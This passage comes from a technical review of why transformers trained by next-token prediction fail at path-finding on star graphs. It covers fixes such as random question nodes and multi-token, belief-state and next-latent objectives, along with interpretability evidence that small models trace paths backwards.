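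| Scattered links, each arm in order | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 | – |
| Masking (stretches of the answer) | 100 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Random node in the question | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | – | – |
| Arm lengths up to this one | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Split trees | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Ranking into the future | 100 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

With five runs per setting, a 20-point gap is a single run, so the table can't rank methods with similar scores, but the contrast with the first row is clear. The random node and the varied lengths are the most informative because they leave the network, next-token prediction and teacher forcing unchanged, and the shortcut remains fully available for every node after the leading one. A network can therefore learn backward tracing and the shortcut together, so blocking the shortcut isn't necessary.

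Two failures also fit the explanation. Varying the number of arms but not their length didn't help in any run, which makes sense because the number of look-ups stays the same. Trees with more than two branches at a fork also mostly failed, even though they contain smaller problems. With several dead-end branches, more than one order is correct, so Frydenlund spread the target evenly over the valid next nodes. In effect, this taught the network to guess evenly among branches, as a failed network already does at the start node.

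Frydenlund had earlier suggested a different explanation, that the task is hard because the answer depends so heavily on one token. Changing the end node changes the whole path, and such functions are hard for transformers to learn. The extreme case is parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where changing any digit reverses the answer. If this were the main difficulty, including several nodes from the arm in the question should help more than including one, but it helped less. With arms of six links, training succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with a single random node and in 3 with a random selection of nodes. Frydenlund doesn't consider this conclusive, because the selection also adds noise.

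The set-up matters almost as much as the method. The Belief State Transformer reports an earlier test with the random node in the question, in which the model didn't learn the task. With the same method, 16 of Frydenlund's 20 runs succeeded on arms of four links. Only 3 of 20 succeeded with a fixed training set, 100 node numbers and the question at the end, as in the original experiments, which may explain the earlier negative result.

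### Rebuilding an arm when there is nothing to choose

Frydenlund also let the networks write a scratchpad of intermediate notes before the answer. When the scratchpad had to contain the arm in reverse, every run succeeded, as expected, since each node then takes one look-up. The other scratchpads were harder, and their failures are more informative about where the difficulty lies.

In one experiment, the network had to list the nodes of the correct arm and could use any order. Listing them backwards from the end node would have made this easy, but the networks never learned to do so. Some runs solved small graphs, including all runs with four links per arm. With eight links, every run succeeded with two arms but none did with four or five, whereas a network that listed the nodes backwards would have succeeded in all these cases. On larger graphs, the networks made mistakes in the list and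 then wrote a wrong path based on it.

In another scratchpad format, the network had to write a pair of nodes for every arm in the graph, either the leading node followed by the end node or the reverse, with the arms in numerical order. The two nodes in a pair are several links apart, so the network can't get from one to the other with a single look-up. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms.

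The networks learned part of the task. They could identify the leading nodes and the end nodes, and could sort whichever kind determined the order. With four arms, a network would write the correct first leading node and then guess its end node, getting it right a quarter of the time. It then guessed among the remaining end nodes, getting the second pair right a third of the time and the third pair half the time. In these runs, the network failed to find the end node even though it already had the leading node and only needed to follow three links, with no decision to make.

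Frydenlund concludes that the hard part of the task is reconstructing the arm, not planning. This is right if planning means comparing options and choosing among them, since taking away the choice didn't make the task learnable. But Bachmann and Nagarajan define their kind of task as one in which the network must determine a later token before it can write an earlier one, and reconstructing an arm internally before writing its first node fits this definition. The pairs experiment therefore narrows the difficulty to following several links in a single forward pass, and is evidence against planning as the source of difficulty only in the narrower sense of choosing among options.

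### Larger graphs

None of the fixes kept working as the graphs grew. Ranking into the future worked on the largest graphs, solving those with two arms of 14 links in three of five runs, but no run solved three arms of that length. Among the methods that keep to next-token prediction, a scratchpad that listed the arm's nodes in numerical order solved graphs with two arms of 11 links in two of five runs. Masking with a mixture of placeholders and wrong nodes solved them in one run.

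Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. Every ranking run with three arms of 14 links beat chance by at least ten percentage points, and Frydenlund interprets such results as progress towards a solution. That is plausible, because runs that start to improve tend to go on to solve the task, but the experiments stopped at 100 million graphs. The same inference can't be made from the tests with varied lengths, because they include arms so short that the question contains the answer, and a network could beat chance on those alone.

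The methods also seem to address different problems. Masking alone failed on five arms of eight links, but when Frydenlund also kept each arm's links in order, three of five runs solved them. This suggests that the causal mask is a separate obstacle. Still, Saparov and colleagues found that their networks also learned less reliably as graphs grew, even though they used more varied graphs and far more training examples. Frydenlund leaves open why a network needs the smaller problems at all.

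### The objective or the task

Later papers have reported the same failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, which Nagarajan co-wrote, reports chance-level accuracy for next-token prediction on star graphs of several sizes, and finds the leading node hard to learn even on its own. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained by next-token prediction struggle with 200,000 graphs, while a model with a different training objective solves close to 100 per cent. The dispute is therefore about what causes the failure and how far it extends beyond star graphs.

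Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is partly right. Frydenlund agrees that the shortcut makes most of the targets useless. But next-token prediction alone doesn't cause the failure, because putting a random node in the question cures it. The failure requires both an objective that draws only one useful target from each answer and training data in which every problem takes the same number of steps.

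The second condition was deliberate. Bachmann and Nagarajan used graphs of one size so that the failure could not be blamed on unfamiliar lengths at test time. This also removed the easier problems from which a network could have learned a single look-up. They acknowledged a related gap in their argument that learning takes a blind search, which assumes that the network could combine any operations in any order. In the earlier example of ten operations and three steps, a network inclined to repeat the same operation at every step has only ten possibilities to try instead of 1,000, and the search is no longer hopeless. They also noted that short arms make the search manageable, which fits the success of next-token prediction on arms of three links.

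Their weaker claim, that next-token prediction may learn less efficiently than training on several future tokens even where it succeeds, has better support. Ranking into the future handled longer arms than any method that kept strictly to next-token prediction, though it used an extra layer. Huang and colleagues also report consistent gains from multi-token prediction on path-finding. The size of the advantage depends on the method, however. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), which used eight-layer transformers, only the model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens had perfect accuracy on five arms of length five, while two versions of multi-token prediction fell short.

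Frydenlund warns against using star graphs to compare new architectures or training methods in this way. If a different question format can take the same network from chance to a full solution, a new method that beats plain next-token prediction may only be supplying the easier problems that the data left out. A fairer comparison would first give the next-token model varied arm lengths or random nodes in the question, then test whether the new method still does better.

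For other kinds of text, Bachmann and Nagarajan offer only a conjecture about story-writing, which Frydenlund hasn't tested either. Ordinary writing contains problems of many lengths, and each word rarely follows from the last as mechanically as it does along an arm, so neither condition for the failure is obviously present. Frydenlund expects the effect on large language models to be small, but sees a greater risk as developers pretrain them on symbolic reasoning problems, in which one token often determines the next.

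## What trained models do inside when they trace backwards

High scores on star graphs can't show whether a model traces backwards, so researchers also examine the vectors and attention weights inside it. In the most detailed study of this kind, Brinkmann and colleagues found that a small transformer does trace backwards. Saparov and colleagues analyzed similar models and found a more parallel procedure, which doesn't always run backwards.

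### Probes, patching and scrubbing

Both groups needed evidence that a vector contains some piece of information and that the model uses it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, provide evidence that the vector contains the information. Brinkmann and colleagues report the probes' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a probe finds most of the true cases with few false positives.

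Activation patching, which Ma and Rui used in their rhyme experiment, tests whether the model uses a vector by replacing it with one from a run with a different correct answer. It does not show what the vector represents.

Causal scrubbing tests a precise claim about what a vector stands for. The researcher finds two inputs for which the claim implies that one component should produce the same output, and swaps that output between them. If the claim is right, the swap should do no harm. The score is

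(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A score of 100 per cent means that the swap cost nothing.

### A six-layer model that climbs trees

Brinkmann and colleagues generated binary trees of 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children. They chose one leaf (a node without children) of each tree as the goal. The prompt lists the 15 links in random order, then gives the goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from root to goal.

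The model has six layers, about 1.2 million weights and a causal mask. Each layer has a single attention head (one set of matching weights), which makes it easier to see where information goes. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees with ordinary next-token prediction. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Their formula gives more than 10¹⁹ possible trees, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

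Here is a tree of the same size, with root 3 and goal 1:

```
3 → 8 → 12 → 5 → 14 → 1
3 → 10 → 15 → 7
10 → 2
8 → 6 → 13 → 11
5 → 4 → 0
14 → 9
```

The model has to write 8 rather than 10 after the 3. Its first layer adds the identity of each link's first node to the position of its second node, so the position of the 1 in 14→1 now also contains 14. This layer also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The later layers then trace the links backwards from the goal.

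| Layer | Node added at the last position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the goal in the question |
| 2 | 14 | link 14→1 |
| 3 | 5 | link 5→14 |
| 4 | 12 | link 12→5 |
| 5 | 8 | link 8→12 |
| 6 | 3 | link 3→8 |

The climb has reached the current node, 3, through 8, so the next node is 8. After writing 8, the model makes another forward pass to find the node after it. That pass starts again from the goal and has one fewer link to climb.

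Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing "deduction heads". A deduction head finds the link whose second node matches the current one and copies its first node, which is the opposite direction to the induction heads behind the one-edge shortcut. Attention copies from the position it matched, so a head that matches on 1 and needs to copy 14 must find both at one position. The first layer is used to put them there, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 links, which is five here.

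The token format makes the task easier than in most star-graph experiments. Each number has one token for the first position in a link and another for the second, so the model doesn't have to infer which position the number is in.

### The evidence for the climb

Probes confirm that this preparation happens in the first layer. A probe on the vector at a link's second node identified the link with an F1 score of 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it. At the link's first node, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask stops that position from seeing the second node. The score for identifying the goal from a position on the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

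Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They hypothesised that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 links above the goal. In the tree above, layer 4 should write 12. If so, swapping in layer 4's output from any other tree with 12 three links above the goal should make no difference, even if the trees have nothing else in common. They made such swaps at each head, and the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five links. A head following branches down from the root would have brought in information about the wrong tree, so this result is hard to reconcile with a forward search.

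For the second layer, they also multiplied out the weight matrices, which showed the head matching the goal to the link that ends there. The later layers were too entangled for this, so the evidence for them comes from scrubbing.

The model was trained on shuffled lists, but this analysis covers only lists that start with the leaves and go up level by level to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report similar mechanisms, with minor variations, in preliminary observations of other orders.

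### Goals more than five links away

Many of the 16-node trees have longer paths than the climb can cover, and the model solves most of those too. One of the examples that Brinkmann and colleagues print has root 9, goal 11 and a path of nine links:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

Five steps from 11 lead only to 15, and the model has to choose between 1 and 7. It does this by running other climbs at positions whose contents it no longer needs, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Some are commas. Others are the first nodes of links, which became redundant when the first layer copied them onwards. At each register position, the model climbs from some node, just as it climbs from the goal at the last position.

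Suppose that one register position starts from 6 and another from 13. After layer 4, the model has three pieces of the path:

- the last position has 11, 10, 12, 6
- one register position has 6, 0, 15, 13
- the other has 13, 5, 1, 9

The final layers can then copy the pieces of the path from the registers to the last position and join them where they overlap, at nodes 6 and 13. That completes the path back to 9, and the next node is 1. Brinkmann and colleagues call this path merging.

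The goal comes after the links in the prompt, so the causal mask hides it from the registers, and they can't use it to select starting points. Instead, the trained weights give each register position a default starting node. One register usually starts from node 6, but uses another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. Most of these climbs must be useless for any given question, but they add no computation, since every position passes through every layer anyway.

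A probe could recover the expected piece of path from the register positions after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses these pieces, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register vectors with ones from another tree. This made no difference when the goal was up to four links away and hardly any at five, but it had a significant effect on longer paths. Even on those paths, the prediction didn't depend entirely on the registers.

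Part of the remainder is a rule of thumb in the last two layers. Their heads attend to every link except those that leave the current node. Each link they attend to lowers the score of its second node and raises the score of its first. In the nine-link example, a node such as 12 is the second node of one link and the first of another, so the effects roughly cancel. The scores of the leaves 11 and 2 only fall. The scores of nodes 1 and 7 only rise, because the heads skip the links that would have lowered them. This singles out 1 and 7 as the children of the current node but doesn't distinguish between them. It would if one of them were a leaf, because a leaf has no outgoing link to raise its score.

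That happens often on long paths. A path of 13 links uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so any side branch is very short. The rule is therefore likely to work on these trees, but only because of their size and how the experimenters generated them. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left the registers and this rule undisturbed in the last two layers, they recovered most of the performance on paths of every length.

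### Sets of nodes that grow with each layer

Saparov and colleagues used a slightly different task. The model receives a graph, a start node and a goal node, and outputs only the next node on the way to the goal. A node can have several incoming links, so the graphs are not trees. Their main models have six layers with one head each and no causal mask.

They found that these models search from every node at the same time. The vector for each node stores a set of nodes that it can reach, or a set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, a node's set grows by adding the set of a node at its edge. On the nine-link path, in the version that stores predecessors, the first layer puts 10 in the set for 11, and likewise gives each of the other nodes the node before it. The second layer adds 12 to the set for 11. The set for 12 now contains 6 and 0, so the third layer adds both. The fourth layer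 copies from 0 and adds 15, 13, 5 and 1. Four layers have gone back eight links, whereas going back one link per layer would take nine layers, including one for preparation.

To check that trained models do this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one by one to see which mattered for the answer, then altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on. From this they built a diagram of the computation for each input. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the correct path to the output. This held for almost all the inputs they examined in trained models but failed in an untrained control model. They acknowledge that the models may also use other heuristics alongside this method on some inputs.

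The sets grow more slowly than they could because many merges don't combine the largest sets available at that layer. Training didn't require faster growth, since the models had more layers than their training problems needed. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained on lookaheads (search depths) of up to 12 also managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond.

They also tested which direction the search runs in two trained models, by recording which nodes on the correct path copied from which in 100 graphs with a lookahead of nine. In one model, each node copied from the node just before it in the first two layers, from the node two back in the third, and from the node four back in the fourth. This is a backward search that doubles its reach, as in the example. In the other model, the first and fourth layers ran mostly backwards, and the second and third mostly forwards.

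Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights. Two models are too few to test this, particularly as one had trained on lookaheads of up to 20 and the other on lookaheads of up to 12. A mixture of directions is not very surprising, though, because going backwards in these graphs doesn't avoid every fork, as it does in a star graph or a tree. Neither direction offers much advantage to a model that searches from all nodes at once.

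### Training graphs and graph size

Whether a model learned to search depended on the graphs it trained on. Saparov and colleagues trained one model on random graphs, one on star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms, and one on their "balanced" graphs, in which every lookahead is equally common and simple clues don't work. Each model trained on 883 million examples of up to 41 nodes. The random-graph model was unreliable on long searches, which random graphs rarely require. The star-graph model did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. The balanced-graph model was close to perfect on all three types.

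Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starts for each graph size, with 236 million examples per run. They counted a run as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5 per cent. Even with balanced graphs, the share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund reads their results as a success rate of under 20 per cent for graphs with more than 40 nodes.

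Making the models larger while keeping the graphs at 31 nodes didn't consistently help. Switching to the causal mask and position encoding that are standard in large language models didn't either. Letting the model write down its search reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training of bigger transformers won't produce robust search. That is a long extrapolation from such small models, and they allow that much larger ones, or training that goes from easy to hard problems, might do better.

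### How general the findings are

Both groups examined tiny models trained only to search graphs. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms, and they point to earlier work in which small changes in settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms for the same task. The two groups' models already differ, since Brinkmann's climbs one link at a time and merges pieces at the end, while Saparov's merge at every node in every layer.

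The mechanism researchers describe also depends on the training data and the method of analysis. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) trained a five-layer model to find short paths and traced how learned features in one layer feed into features in the next. To predict the 5 in the path 4→5→7, the model merged the links 4→5 and 5→7, which doesn't show whether it started from 4 or from 7. The model had also memorised links from training and could list a node's neighbours without any graph in the prompt. Memorising links was useful because all its training graphs were pieces of one large fixed graph. Brinkmann and colleagues drew a new random tree for each example, so there were no lasting links to memorise.

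The theoretical limits on such models are high. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) puts the reach of L attention layers at 3ᴸ links, because each layer can triple the distance. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes an exact construction in which each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the model checks before every move. It also reports that trained large models seem to search only approximately, with heuristics. The small models above also fall short of these limits, and the leaf rule shows that even a very accurate one may guess when it can climb no further.

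Researchers have since examined whether models trained on star graphs search forwards or backwards. Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer model to predict two tokens ahead, and report that it attends first to the end node and then to the node before it. Xu and colleagues use attention patterns to tell forward from backward strategies.

Models can also work backwards in their output instead of inside the network. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares left-to-right models with diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. On star graphs, the diffusion models filled in the path from the goal to the start, so each node took one look-up. The left-to-right models had to work out the whole path before writing its first node, and the number of training examples they needed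 rose much faster with graph size. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked both types for the reversed path, or for the leading node alone. The diffusion models' advantage thus came from the freedom to write backwards, not from a better way of tracing several links at once.

### Why trees teach what star graphs do not

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model with the same objective, teacher forcing and causal mask as Frydenlund, whose networks stayed at chance on star graphs with nine nodes. Their model learned its task from 150,000 examples, whereas Frydenlund's networks still failed after 100 million. The different graphs are the most likely reason for the different results.

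In the 16-node tree with root 3 and goal 1, the model faces four real choices on its way to the goal:

| Current node | Choice | Look-ups back from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 or 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 or 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 or 10 | 4 |

A model that has only learned to copy the goal chooses correctly at node 14. With one look-up it also chooses correctly at node 5, and each further look-up it learns lets it choose correctly at one or more other forks in this tree. A star graph with arms of five links contains only the hardest of these choices, which needs four look-ups, so a model that can do only three still has to guess.

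Trees also weaken the one-edge shortcut. Huang and colleagues found that next-token prediction failed on their star graphs but improved on binary trees as they added data or enlarged the model. They attribute this to the missing shortcut. But a tree that forks at every step also supplies easier choices, so their experiment can't show which change caused the improvement. Frydenlund's random-node experiment separated the two by leaving the shortcut in place, and the networks still learned, which suggests that the easier choices matter more.

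Frydenlund explains the success of Saparov and colleagues in the same way, since their graphs vary in shape and search length. He also suspects that in the best training graphs, every smaller problem would differ from the full problem only in the number of steps. This might be part of why balanced graphs work so well, but nobody has tested it directly.

Star graphs may be easier for left-to-right models than this comparison implies. The left-to-right models that Trainin and colleagues trained learned smaller star graphs, with arms of a fixed length. These models had to predict the list of links as well as the answer, and training on the answer alone took far more examples. Predicting the list may give the model some training in connecting links, since it has to track which nodes can still appear.

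## Training a model to predict several tokens ahead

Frydenlund's ranking objective gave each position targets beyond the next node. Multi-token prediction is a more common way of doing this. At each position, the model predicts the next token and also one or more of the tokens after it. With a look-ahead of *k* tokens, training minimises

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log *p*ₘ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ)

where T is the length of the text, *m* runs from 1 to *k*, and *p*ₘ is the probability that the model's *m*-th output gives to the token *m* places ahead. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction. The input still contains the correct earlier tokens, so the one-edge shortcut stays available to the first output, which it doesn't in teacherless training.

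After training, Huang and colleagues discard every output except the first. Some developers keep the others to draft several tokens at once, which speeds up text generation but is a separate benefit.

The ten-node example shows what the extra targets add. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7, and the look-ahead is two:

| Last token read | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| = | 4, copied from the question | 8, two look-ups back from 7 |
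| 4 | 8, two look-ups back from 7 | 2, one look-up back from 7 |
| 8 | 2, by the shortcut | 7, copied from the question |
| 2 | 7, copied from the question | – |

Next-token prediction trains only the first output, which never has to find 2 by going back from 7. The second output supplies that intermediate problem, and Frydenlund's explanation of the failure suggests this should help. But the objective doesn't require backward tracing, because on a longer arm the second output can often reach its target by following two links forwards from the node just revealed. Huang and colleagues have a different explanation, based on how the error signal reaches each layer, and they prove it for a two-layer model.

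### Parallel outputs and extra layers

In the parallel design, which Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, one shared stack of layers produces a vector at each position, and separate outputs predict different future tokens from that vector. No output receives the others' predictions. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 uses a sequential design instead. An extra transformer layer receives the main model's vectors and the true next token, and predicts the token after that. A further layer can do the same for the token one position later.

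The two designs put different demands on the main model. In the example, a parallel output has to get the 2 from the vector at the 4. The sequential layer receives the 8 and can attend to the earlier positions, so it could find the 2 with the one-edge shortcut. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) objects to the sequential design because the extra layers can do the work, and then the main vectors need not contain anything about future tokens. Ordinary next-token generation doesn't use those extra layers.

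Parallel outputs can miss how the tokens they predict depend on one another. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four equally likely texts, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which the first letter determines whether the other two match. Just after the first letter, A and B are equally likely in both remaining places. Parallel outputs therefore predict each letter equally well if the vector omits whether the text began with D or S, although that letter determines which pairs are possible. This weakness can't explain a failure on star graphs, because the prompt there determines the whole path, so outputs that get each node right also get the path right. Such a failure must come from the network's size or from what the network learns in training.

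### Star graphs, trees and number puzzles

Huang and colleagues used the simplest form of the parallel design, with one linear output per future token and no extra layers. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes each, including the start, a model with 16 million weights and a look-ahead of two wrote every test path correctly after training on 500,000 graphs. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for every amount of training data. Larger models gave similar results.

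They then used their binary trees, which block the shortcut, to test whether multi-token prediction helps only by avoiding it. Models trained either way learned the trees to some extent, but multi-token prediction did better in most settings, most clearly when the data or the model was small. The extra targets must therefore do more than compensate for the shortcut.

A test on a larger standard transformer comes closest to showing how the trained model works. The transformer had eight layers and 25 million weights, and was trained on a million star graphs, each with five arms of five nodes. With next-token prediction, it reached 97 per cent accuracy on the training graphs and 20 per cent on new ones, which is chance. With a look-ahead of three, it reached 100 per cent on both. Huang and colleagues then averaged the attention weights over all eight heads and 544 test graphs, at the point where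 the model chooses the leading node. The next-token model attended mostly to the start node, in the last two layers, whereas the look-ahead model attended mostly to the end node, in layers 3 and 4.

Huang and colleagues regard this as confirmation of backward tracing. Attention to the end node in the middle layers fits a model that starts there and uses the remaining layers to trace the path back. But any correct solver has to use the end node somewhere, including one that follows all five arms forwards and then checks which of them reaches it. Averaging over heads also hides the order of the look-ups. Brinkmann and colleagues could show that their model traces backwards because they swapped the output of each layer between trees, but Huang and colleagues did nothing comparable on this model.

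The other two tasks measure accuracy only. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 make 24 through 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause involves three variables. Huang and colleagues used formulas with 7 variables and 45 clauses. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

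| Look-ahead | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next token only) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain is small on Countdown, where a second token adds almost nothing, and very large on 3-SAT. A random formula with this many clauses has about 0.3 solutions on average, so one that can be solved usually has only one or a few, and a wrong first value then rules out a correct answer. This makes 3-SAT a good test of whether a model works out its answer before starting to write. It doesn't test backward tracing, because the problem has no chain and no given end to start from. Countdown has a known end, and a solver could work back from 24 to 720 ÷ 30, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the model did.

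### Reading from both ends in training

Hu and colleagues go further and train on the text in both directions. Their Belief State Transformer has two encoders. One reads a prefix of the text from left to right and the other reads a suffix from right to left, and each produces a single vector. From the two vectors together, an output network predicts the token after the prefix and the token before the suffix. For a prefix that ends at position *t* and a suffix that starts at position *t* + *k*, the loss is

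−log *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | F, B) − log *p*(*x*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | F, B)

where F is the prefix vector and B the suffix vector. Training covers every prefix and suffix with at least one token between them. Suppose the prefix runs up to the 4 in the answer and the suffix is just 7. The model must then predict 8 as the next token and 2 as the previous one. If the suffix is 2, 7, both predictions are 8.

The second prediction takes a single backward look-up, since 8→2 is the only link that ends in 2. But the suffix encoder receives only 2 and 7, and the output network receives only the two vectors, so the prefix vector has to contain the information that 8 leads to 2. At test time, the suffix is empty, and the model writes the path forwards as usual, using only the prefix.

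Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of star graph, one with two arms of 4 links, one with five arms of 4 links and one with two arms of 19 links. A six-layer version of the new model solved all three, while the teacherless method solved only the smallest. Next-token prediction never beat guessing, with or without a random node in the training question. The new model also did no better than guessing when they removed either the previous-token prediction or the backward encoder.

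Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why next-token prediction struggles, by converting parity problems into star graphs. They place two arms side by side, and each digit of a binary string determines whether the arms cross at that level. The end node then lies on the first arm if the number of crossings is even and on the second if it is odd. Finding the leading node on these graphs therefore requires computing parity, which is known to be hard to learn by gradient training when the strings are long. This is compatible with Frydenlund's successful runs, because those included shorter problems, and parity is easy to learn on short strings.

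On graphs with two arms of 4 links, Hu and colleagues trained small networks to read the later nodes from the prefix vector. These networks could recover the whole path from the Belief State Transformer's vector but not from the next-token model's. Nodes near the end of the path became readable first, and earlier nodes later, as Bachmann and Nagarajan saw in teacherless training. This order may reflect look-ups that extend backwards, but the last node is given in the question, so it should come first under almost any method. The same kind of probe also recovered more of the list of links from the Belief State Transformer's vector, so that vector may store much of the graph, not just an arm that the model has already traced.

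On a data set of short children's stories, the original version of the method needed twice as many encoder weights during training as a standard model and ran about 15 times slower. A later version, which shared encoders and used only a sample of the prefix-suffix pairs, was about four times slower than the standard model.

The method also allows a test that the others don't, because the experimenter can supply a real suffix when the model writes. Hu and colleagues gave the model the start and end of 100 stories and had it write the middle. GPT-4, as judge, preferred its version 64 per cent of the time (confidence interval 54 to 74 per cent) to that of a model trained on rearranged text to fill gaps. Writing towards an end given in the input is closer to the novelist's problem than a star graph is, but GPT-4's preference doesn't show that the model chose earlier events by reasoning back from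 later ones.

### Predicting the tokens jointly, or predicting the next vector

Ahn and colleagues wanted most of this benefit with less computation. Like DeepSeek's design, their joint token prediction uses the true intermediate tokens in training, but its prediction layer has no access to the rest of the text. To predict the 2 from the position of the 4, a single small attention layer receives the vector at the 4 and the true next token, 8. Because this layer can't see the list of links, the vector must already contain what follows 8. In principle, a vector that stored 9→1, 8→2 and 5→10 would work as well as one that identified the correct arm, so this design too encourages the model to carry information forward without forcing it to trace backwards.

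Ahn and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on star graphs with node numbers up to 50, using new graphs in every batch. Joint token prediction solved graphs with two arms of 4 or 9 links and five arms of 4 links. Parallel outputs solved only the smallest of these, and they report that DeepSeek's design also struggled. With seven arms of 6 links, joint prediction had not reached full accuracy after 20,000 batches, or about 20 million graphs. They do not analyze what their trained models compute, so the results only measure accuracy.

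*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses future vectors instead of future tokens as the extra prediction targets. A small extra network takes the transformer's final vector at one position and the true next token, and predicts the final vector at the next position. In the example, it takes the vector at the 4 and the token 8, and predicts the vector at the 8. That vector contains the model's forecast of the next token, 2, so the vector at the 4 must already contain information about the 2. Since every vector must help to predict the one after it, information about later tokens can spread to earlier positions during training. The full loss adds two terms to next-token prediction, one for the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and one for disagreement between the token forecasts they give. The extra network isn't needed at test time.

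On Countdown, a next-token model solved 33.1 per cent of problems. Adding one future step raised this to 39.2 per cent with parallel outputs, 39.0 with joint prediction and 54.8 with next-latent prediction. With eight future steps, the three methods scored similarly, at 57.3, 55.0 and 58.7 per cent in the same order. These figures aren't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 60 to 65 per cent, because the training sets differ, the prompts here include eight blank "pause" tokens that give the model extra computation, and the test includes target numbers held out of training.

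The researchers also checked whether each equation the models wrote was true. Most false equations came last, when a model had run out of numbers and wrote something like 7 × 3 = 24 to reach the target. With one future step, 54.8 per cent of the final equations from next-latent prediction were true, against 42.3 per cent for the next best method. This is evidence that the model looks ahead, because its early steps more often leave a way to reach the target. The result does not establish whether it finds those steps by working back from the target, and the researchers did not study the structure of the learned vectors.

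### Why the rankings disagree

The same method succeeds on star graphs in one study and fails on them in another. In the table, 5 × 4 means five arms of four links each.

| Study | Training graphs | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 500,000 to 1 million, fixed | Parallel outputs: 2 × 4, 5 × 4 | Next-token prediction: 2 × 4, 5 × 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 million per shape | Belief State Transformer: 2 × 4, 5 × 4, 2 × 19 | Teacherless: 5 × 4, 2 × 19 |
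| Ahn and colleagues | New in every batch | Joint prediction: 2 × 4, 2 × 9, 5 × 4 | Parallel outputs: 2 × 9, 5 × 4 |
| *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* | 200,000, fixed | Next-latent prediction: 2 × 9, 5 × 4, 7 × 6 | Belief State Transformer: 7 × 6 |

The next-latent researchers went back to Bachmann and Nagarajan's original conditions, with 200,000 graphs and node numbers up to 100, where only their own method solved all three shapes and joint prediction no longer did. They attribute the difference from the earlier results to the number of graphs and the range of node numbers. They say Hu and colleagues drew new graphs throughout. Hu and colleagues instead report 8 million examples per data set, which is still forty times the original 200,000.

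With an endless supply of graphs, a model can't reach a low loss by memorising them, and a failure means that training didn't find the solution. With 200,000 graphs, a model can memorise them all, so the comparison also favours methods that learn more from each graph. Next-latent prediction is the best of these methods when data are scarce, but nobody has compared them all when data are plentiful.

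The results for parallel outputs on five arms of 4 links are harder to explain. Parallel outputs reached 100 per cent for Huang and colleagues on a million fixed graphs, but failed for Ahn and colleagues, who had far more data. The most likely causes are differences between the networks. Huang and colleagues used eight layers and plain linear outputs, so the shared layers had to do all the look-ups. Ahn and colleagues used six layers and gave each extra output its own transformer layer, which could do look-ups that the first output never receives. No study has varied the number of layers and the type of output separately.

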